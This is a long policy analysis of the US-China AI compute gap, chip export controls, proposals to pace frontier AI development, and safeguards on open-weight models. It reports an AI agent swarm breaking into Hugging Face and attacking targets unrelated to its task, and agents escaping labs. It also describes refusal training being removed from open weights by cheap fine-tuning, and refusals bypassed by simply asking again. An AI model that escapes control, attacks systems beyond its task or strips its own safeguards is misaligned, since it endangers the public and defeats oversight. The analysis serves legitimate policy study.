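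Private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year on AI, more than the total private investment counted for China. Spending by Microsoft and the other American giants is left out too, so including it all would raise both countries' totals. Even a Chinese company with plenty of money still can't legally buy the best American chips.

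### How many chips can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, the totals are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's margins of error, the share reaches only 6%.

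The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch's breakdown of Huawei's output shows how few chips use Chinese HBM:

| Huawei chips in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese, in place of HBM |
| 430,000 | Foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by 2025 |
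| 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. China's own HBM production is growing, but Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply, and to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Huawei's output of computing power could therefore still be around 1% of Nvidia's if it used only Chinese HBM. If smugglers supplied another ten times that much HBM, it would reach about 11%.

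In June testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave a lower estimate for Huawei. He put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. By Epoch's figures, a B300 is equivalent to roughly 3.4 H100s. That makes the American total about 23 million H100-equivalents, the same as Epoch's estimate for Nvidia, and Huawei's total 210,000 to 540,000. Epoch's estimate for Huawei is up to four times as high as Feith's, but Huawei is far behind in both.

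Huawei does better on some other measures. It links 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Epoch estimates that Huawei's best chip, at an assumed price of $20,000, may offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's. Bandwidth matters when a model is generating an answer, because the chip spends much of that time reading from memory. Huawei's chips may therefore be reasonable value for running models for customers, though they are poor value for training.

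The gap in production, about 26 to one, is much wider than the gap in the compute each side has, which is six or nine to one. Some of the difference is because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China has other chipmakers. Much of the rest must come from American chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented.

### Near-frontier models on fewer chips

Moonshot released Kimi K3 when China had perhaps a seventh of America's compute, but the model was only about three months behind. Anyone who argues that compute decides everything has to explain why the gap was so small.

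Efficient design is part of the answer, but DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and American labs can use them too. If a new technique makes every chip three times as productive in both countries, the ratio of their effective computing power stays the same. Efficiency helps China close the gap only if its labs find methods that American labs don't have or can't use.

A better answer may be that training one good model takes only a small part of a country's chips. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, says this claim still needs checking against engineering estimates. But China has enough chips for such a training run. If Meituan's chips were as good as Huawei's average chip in 2026, they equalled about 29,000 H100s, or about 3% of Huawei's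 output for the year.

China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* takes Meituan's announcement as a sign that controls have failed at their main purpose, which was to prevent training at this scale. If Meituan's claim is true, that conclusion is fair for a single run. But the controls could still limit how many failed experiments a lab can absorb, how many customers it can serve, and how many companies can attempt a run of this size at once.

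Most developers still prefer not to train on Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that Chinese labs will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. The labs can use Chinese chips if they must, but at a higher cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to be used for training.

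### Electricity

China's clearest advantage is in power generation, as David Sacks conceded in January. China adds generating capacity much faster than the United States does, and *US vs China* concludes that power limits American data centres in a way it doesn't limit Chinese ones.

For now, China's electricity supply helps it less than it might, because it has few chips to run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Cheap electricity does make inefficient chips less of a drawback. But power would matter far more if American companies had to leave chips in warehouses for lack of it, because that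 would narrow the gap even if China made no extra chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, a commentary that ChinaTechNews republished in December 2026, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that the company broke no trade laws. If all $10 billion had been spent on B300s at about $40,000 each, it would have bought 250,000 chips, with the computing power of about 850,000 H100s. That is nearly as much computing power as Huawei's chips will provide from a full year of production. The real amount is clearly still significant, though probably smaller, because smugglers charge extra and some of the chips must be older models.

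Renting computing power was easier, and mostly legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the cloud wasn't an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese lab that couldn't buy a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre in another country.

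Washington may have had reasons to leave cloud access open. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that it let the government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them as customers of American firms and left the government a threat to use later. Attention then turned to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium, the Commerce Department reportedly delayed for months before blacklisting Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on 23 November.

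The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission titled the AI chapter of its November report "Silicon to Sovereignty". Radio Free Asia (2026) counts 30 recommendations in the full report, ten of them priorities, and lists chips among the report's main subjects. The Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times (2026), a newspaper hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, headlined the finding that China relies on Nvidia chips to strengthen its military AI. If so, Chinese substitutes weren't yet good or plentiful enough even for military users, who have the most reason to avoid American technology.

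### The controls in December 2026

The rules now depend on the chip, the buyer and the place where the chip is running.

| What a Chinese company wants | The American rule |
|---|---|
| To buy Nvidia's H200, or something weaker | Officials have decided case by case since January |
| To buy a more powerful chip, such as Nvidia's Blackwell | Outside the January policy, so officials normally refuse |
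| To buy advanced chips for a subsidiary abroad | The seller needs a licence |
| To rent many advanced chips in an overseas data centre | The data centre's suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November |

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 change. Before that, officials refused license applications by default. The new conditions are strict on paper. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Chinese buyer has to vet its own customers, and the exporter has to confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely or after the sale.

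In the short run, the number of H200s sold to China could matter more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million of them equal more than three years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. Beijing has its own reservations about these sales because it wants Chinese companies to stop using American chips.

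The rule on subsidiaries dates from 2023, but some companies apparently doubted that it still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May that it did.

The November rule is the largest recent change. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, although the Commerce Department normally writes chip rules. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

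For an H100, that is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, or only about 220 B300s. Epoch estimates that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so no lab could train one within the limit. A Chinese company might try to rent a few hundred chips in each of many data centres, but linked data centres count as one, and chips in unlinked ones are hard to use for a single training run. Small rentals would work better for serving customers.

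Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the company receiving them is American. It exempts the recommendation systems of shops and social networks, which could become a loophole because the same chips can also train language models.

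Data centres inside the United States may be another loophole in the export controls. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May that a sale to a company operating in America isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, which leaves BIS with few ways to restrict remote access there. The new rule mainly concerns overseas data centres.

Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this overseas access entirely. The forecast comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Business Times, and it has not been tested. If each new model is three months behind when it comes out, then with six months between releases the lag grows to nine months before the next one arrives, and averages six. With a year between releases, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. China as a whole would lose less ground if other labs released models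 in between, but several of them also rent chips abroad.

Congress wants to go further. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers had agreed by 3 December to put three export control bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. H200 sales could continue case by case.
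- The Chip Security Act, as first proposed, would make chipmakers build in a way to check where exported chips are.
- The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips, and would press allies such as the Netherlands to match American restrictions.

The House text of 8 December includes all three measures. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. When lawmakers first moved to add them in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

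### Do controls slow China or speed up its chipmakers?

Critics have argued since 2022 that export controls push China to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* concedes that the controls bought time but blames them for a parallel Chinese industry that doesn't need the West. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also points to smuggling, uneven enforcement by allies and the cost to American companies.

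Rhodium's scenarios for 2030 show what is at stake. The figures are the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese firms.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | It grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, with rented access through American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement, and no H200 sales | 17 | 5 |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement always leaves America further ahead. Critics argue that strict controls make Chinese production grow faster. If they are right, the choice is between the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, and the ratio is five to one in both.

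The two policies would still differ in the meantime. Rhodium puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 at 12 under strict enforcement and seven under the looser policy. If the American total is the same in both cases, Chinese firms would have about 40% less compute that year under strict enforcement. The value of that temporary advantage depends largely on whether AI starts to speed up its own development before 2030.

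The critics probably exaggerate how much the controls change China's plans. Beijing was already trying to do without American chips, and a shortage of memory and advanced manufacturing equipment is holding Huawei back. More demand from Chinese labs brings Huawei's suppliers more money without getting them that equipment.

If the controls were working, releases would slow at several Chinese labs, the lag on held-out tests would rise above 14 months, Epoch's maximum since 2023, and Chinese cloud companies would raise prices or ration access. Slower releases alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because they could also result from American labs blocking distillation, which began only weeks before the November rule.

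Evidence for the critics would include a model within about three months of the frontier whose developer could show that it had used only Chinese chips from start to finish. It would also include Chinese HBM production running well ahead of Epoch's forecast, so that Nvidia's advantage in 2028 was, say, four to one instead of 11 to one. Higher Huawei sales alone wouldn't prove much, because they would rise anyway as Chinese labs lost other suppliers. The extra Chinese chips would have to replace the 40% that strict enforcement took away. The models to watch are those Chinese labs start training after 17 February, when the grace period for existing data centres ends.

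## What the lead means for slowing AI development

Export controls protect America's lead over China. In the autumn of 2026, politicians and AI companies argued about whether the United States could safely give up some of that lead. If the best Chinese model is eight months behind, American labs could in principle use part of that time to test their models and work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) and still stay ahead. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Opponents think eight months is too small a lead to risk.

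People who think the American lead is large often oppose slowing AI development, even though a large lead would leave more room to do so. President Trump, for example, says America is far ahead and opposes slowing down. Some of the strongest supporters of a slowdown think the lead is much too short for America to slow down and still stay ahead.

### Amodei's two essays

The best-known plan comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and attacked other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

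The September essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
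3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed the call by the same evening, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a lab that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. The agency could also stop a company from training a model that had become too capable for its safeguards. Parekh thinks this comes close to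 a licence to train and considers it the essay's most far-reaching idea.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic's own first steps are small. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

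Stanton (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Congress may be more receptive from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Any bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Why the plan includes chip controls

Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. America's lead is too short to provide that much time. Most estimates for 2026 put China three to nine months behind, and even the 14-month maximum in Epoch AI's series would cover one year but not two.

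Suppose pacing slows American labs so that they make 24 months' progress in 36 months. If China starts eight months behind and works at full speed, it will overtake them. It would stay behind only if it worked at less than 89% of full speed, or less than 78% if it started only four months behind. If it started 14 months behind, it could work at full speed and still be two months behind at the end. For the American lead to stay the same, whatever its initial size, China would also have to slow by a third.

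China could slow that much because it agreed to or because it lacked chips, and Amodei wants to try both. In his September essay, he asks the US government not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* quoted his prediction that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

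In the November essay, Amodei backs the three chip bills in the annual defence bill. He also argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This argument is more plausible for a wait of a few months than for the extra year or two.

### What a 90-day wait would cost

The table below shows how 90-day waits would affect American leads of different lengths if China didn't slow down. The middle columns assume that each wait delays American labs by the full 90 days, or about three months.

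| China's lag at the start | Lead left after one wait | Full waits before China catches up | Lead left after a five-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 | China ahead by 1 month |
| 8 months | 5 months | 2 | 3 months |
| 14 months | 11 months | 4 | 9 months |

The last column is probably the most realistic. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that modelled applying the wait to every improved model from January 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of about 3.5 to five months, though the uncertainty is large.

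Repeated waits delay AI progress by less than their combined length because a lab can continue its research with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that repeated 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. They concluded that Amodei's proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

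The first assumption to examine is that China would not adopt the same delay in AI development, because the US lead would stay roughly the same if it did. The delay would also have to bind American labs equally, since a lab that ignored it could keep developing more capable models.

Copying is harder to account for. Suppose a third of China's progress comes from American models, and American labs make no progress for three months. If that third stopped immediately, China would make only two months' progress, and a four-month lag would shrink to two months instead of one. But China's progress would probably slow later than that, because a lab that is four months behind still has four months of American work to copy. And if Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, the lead could disappear at once, however fast American labs had been working.

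The wait also wouldn't stop a company from selling a new model or giving it to people who defend computer networks. The United States would keep its best model but lose time developing the next one.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because the company's researchers keep working during the pause and can use their improved methods when training begins. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

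Three days is about 2.5% of a four-month lead, and it's hard to see how China could exploit so little time. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it for every model and other labs did the same. AI that could do nearly all white-collar work would then arrive about four weeks later.

Some critics think this slowdown is too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Even if there were six more generations of Claude before AI reached dangerous levels, waiting 14 days for each would add up to only 84 days.

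Other methods could provide more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that independent auditors check how AI companies use their chips, and that companies move most of those chips from capabilities research to safety research and serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by a year. Amodei prefers limits based on what models can do, because such limits reward a company for making its models safer.

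A year is longer than most estimates of China's lag, and Larsen and Dean don't think even a year would be enough. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

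### Forethought's case that America can afford it

Parrack, whose estimate of a nine-to-one compute advantage appeared in the previous section, doesn't think the lead in models is the right measure of how much the United States could slow down. American labs could limit research and keep using AI everywhere else. Even if Chinese and American models became equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies for business, military use or the defense of computer networks.

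Pacing may also slow development less than it appears to. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, and it would give labs time to protect their models from spies. Parrack warns that the US can't rely on its lead while China could steal or copy much of it.

The plan would still leave American research faster than Chinese research. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, an American lab using twice as much research compute as a Chinese rival would work about 1.4 times as fast. That is less than the 1.9 times Parrack estimates for a lab using its full compute advantage, but it is enough to make the lead grow.

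China's lag hasn't grown steadily, even with the United States using its full compute advantage. If American labs cut their research to twice the amount done in China, the gap may narrow.

Parrack considers three objections:

- China might pool its compute while American companies couldn't.
- Export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly.
- The United States might lose its lead by accident.

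Even if China pooled its compute into a single project, that project would have less than each of five equal American companies. If export controls failed and the ratio of American to Chinese compute fell from nine to three, the United States would need a sixth of its compute to match a China that put half of its own into research, up from an eighteenth. Pacing would therefore become harder but still be possible.

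If the lead shrank by accident, American labs could quickly move chips back into research because they would still own the chips. But they would have to notice in time, and the official estimate of the lag was out of date by December. A policy of slowing down until China gets close needs better measurement of the lead than Washington has now.

### The case against slowing down

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump dismissed calls for the government to slow AI development. He said that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump's posts in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, a column for the website UnHerd.

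On this view, a large lead isn't a reason to slow down. If the first country to build AI that can improve itself gains a lasting advantage, an eight-month lead decides who wins, and nobody should give it up for precautions of uncertain value. The estimates of the lead may also be wrong, as Amodei's own surprise at Kimi K3 suggests.

Bessent made a simpler argument on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that America would lose its advantage under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi Xijia (2026) reported the remarks in the *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

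These arguments are stronger against a complete American halt than against Amodei's plan, which does not propose one. Bessent's argument would also no longer apply if Beijing agreed to slow down and let inspectors check.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was using regulation to burden its competitors. Anthropic could benefit from rules that small companies and developers of open models found expensive. But Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the rules shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Neither position would help Anthropic much if it wanted to make life easier for itself. Even if Sacks is right about the motive, that doesn't change how far behind China is or whether the models are dangerous.

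The newsletter essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI development alone, since China's cooperation is supposedly needed only because China might otherwise overtake it. Anyone who says that Chinese labs get much of their progress from American models has less reason to expect those labs to race ahead if American labs slowed, because copying rarely puts a follower ahead.

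### Is it a race at all?

Some people object to both sides' assumption that the two countries are in a race. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) wants Amodei to explain which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model doesn't automatically bring military domination, since factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those, the United States might no longer control it. Bauschard still agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues.

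Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race to China back to 2017, when Beijing announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. It argues that the idea of a race misrepresents China's aims and harms cooperation when countries most need it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly blames the rivalry for slowing work on international safety rules.

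The critics are right that Beijing's policy is largely about putting AI to use, as the AI Plus targets show. But Chinese labs seem to feel that they are racing. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expected AI to match his specialised programming within six months to a year. Liu kept working on it because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped. He also wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheaply available to everyone.

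Many American researchers justify their own work in a similar way. Two groups can race because each believes the other is racing, even if neither government has decided what winning would mean.

### Beijing's reply

China's government responded to Amodei within two days. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Stan points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun blamed "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" for disrupting global AI governance and called on all sides to work together.

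Chinese researchers told *Global Times* that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The first complaint accurately describes the plan, which calls for China to slow down voluntarily while the United States openly tries to widen its lead. Beijing has little reason to sign an agreement that leaves the controls in place, though an American might defend them as insurance in case China refuses.

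Despite this reaction, Beijing might still accept some form of pacing. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written just before that month's talks, argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to worry, because an AI that escaped human control could cause chaos across China and threaten the party's rule. The party probably thinks it has its own labs under control, so the danger it sees is an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. Xi Jinping had recently said that AI should always be under human control, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

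China's state broadcaster set two conditions for talks. The two sides should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and any rules should apply equally to American companies, with third-party audits. The think tank considers much of the second condition already met or soon to be met, since several states were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from January 2028. Amodei's embedded evaluators would also help meet it.

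The first condition is harder to meet because a model that can break into a power grid, like the chips used to train it, is both a security threat and a competitive product.

### What the talks have produced

The two governments had some experience to build on, having reached an agreement in November 2024 on the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested following it with official talks on other military uses.

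Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the Center for American Progress recommended five results to aim for:

- an emergency line for urgent AI safety problems
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat
- a regular working group on pacing
- a joint declaration that both sides should publish research on alignment and control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

Bessent was due to lead the American delegation, though according to one report before the meeting, it would not discuss AI at all. Afterwards the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. These cover the first item and part of the third. An incident channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, but the channel does not slow AI development.

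Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

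If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. But keeping a person involved in a decision to fire is different from slowing the development of the AI that recommends it. Neither country has publicly committed to pacing AI development, let alone to the "verified slowdown" lasting perhaps a decade that safety researchers proposed in July, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026).

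### Would a narrower gap make agreement likelier?

The size of the gap affects how much each government would gain from an agreement to slow AI development. If China were 14 months behind and both countries slowed equally, China would be accepting second place, and Beijing would presumably want something in return, such as chips. If the gap were only a few weeks, the same deal would preserve a near tie. That would suit Beijing better, but officials in Washington who thought they could still win might refuse.

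A narrow gap also makes cheating more dangerous. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed and China secretly returns to full speed. It then gains half a month on the United States every month:

| China's lag when it starts cheating | Time until it catches up |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months |
| 8 months | 16 months |
| 14 months | 28 months |

If inspectors took six months to discover the cheating, a four-month American lead would shrink to one month, and a 14-month lead would shrink to 11. A larger lead would therefore let Washington accept weaker inspections, but it would also make an agreement less necessary, because America could slow down by itself for longer.

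Tighter chip controls could give American labs more time while making Beijing less willing to cooperate. Washington could offer to relax some controls in exchange for inspections, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place. Relaxing them would also give China the means to catch up faster if the deal collapsed.

Bessent said in May that China was willing to talk because America was in the lead. The timing of the autumn talks suggests another explanation, since they followed a summer in which Kimi K3 narrowed the gap and AI agents escaped from American labs. The clearest result of the talks was a channel for reporting incidents, which both governments found easier to agree on than the question of who should be ahead.

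## Safeguards for open models and rules on Chinese AI

An agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow AI development would apply to future models, but it couldn't affect GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public.

An American company can restrict who uses its closed model, but this protects others only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one. That release also ends what AISI calls the preparation time for people who defend computer networks.

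### The head start from Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale because it feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks among the first partners. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this work.

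Most of these organisations make widely used software. If Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, it can send the fix to a huge number of devices, whereas a hospital with the same model could protect only itself. But hospitals outside the programme had to wait for their suppliers' fixes. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, notes that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

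How long the head start lasted depends on the skill. For finding flaws, it may have been only 70 days, the time between Anthropic's announcement and the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Sivesind (2026) wrote in *Alert* had matched Mythos in targeted bug-finding tests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic was more concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into partial exploits and combine them into a complete attack.

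If Anthropic's September comparison is right, GLM-5.3 could do this too. Z.ai announced the model 129 days after Mythos Preview and was due to release the weights 14 days later.

Defenders need part of that time to install fixes. Suppose a hospital needs 60 days to install an update. If the open model arrives on day 143, the hospital's suppliers have 83 days to find a flaw and write the fix. If it arrives on day 120, they have 60 days. Shortening the lag by about a sixth therefore cuts the suppliers' time by more than a quarter.

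Once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos Preview, restricting Mythos Preview does little to stop attackers and mostly keeps it from defenders who aren't on Anthropic's list. By August Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5, and faced a new deadline, the release of an open model that matches it. In May, JPMorganChase had advised companies to assume that China would develop comparable technology. It warned those in finance, energy and defence supply chains that state-backed attacks would then become more dangerous.

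### Why safeguards on open weights come off

Most of a closed model's safeguards, such as account checks and programs that screen requests, are outside the model, so a downloaded model comes without them.

The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It adjusts the model's weights, so further training can undo it. The House committees that investigated Chinese models reported that GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after an estimated $4,400 of work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Only one person has to pay for this work, because the altered weights can then spread as easily as the originals.

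Some attackers wouldn't need to alter the weights. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help with exploit development even when it was working as an agent.

Developers can test an open model before releasing its weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do so. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting restriction at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Two weeks may give a developer time to improve its refusal training, but it is too short for a hospital that takes two months to install an update.

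AISI thinks no current method can guarantee the safety of an open model, though a combination of methods could reduce the risk. A developer might leave attack techniques out of the training data so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to unlock. That would be difficult for hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them.

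### What the House committees found

On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report called "Beijing's AI Playbook". They were more concerned about the AI that American companies were running than about who might attack those companies.

The investigation took seven months. The chairmen began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, and later added the food delivery company DoorDash. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, investigators reviewed the companies' documents and internal evaluations, received classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics. The companies' answers, as Bot Mutiny describes them, are the most informative part:

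- Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, its leading model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public found out only after an independent developer had identified it.
- DoorDash had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs.

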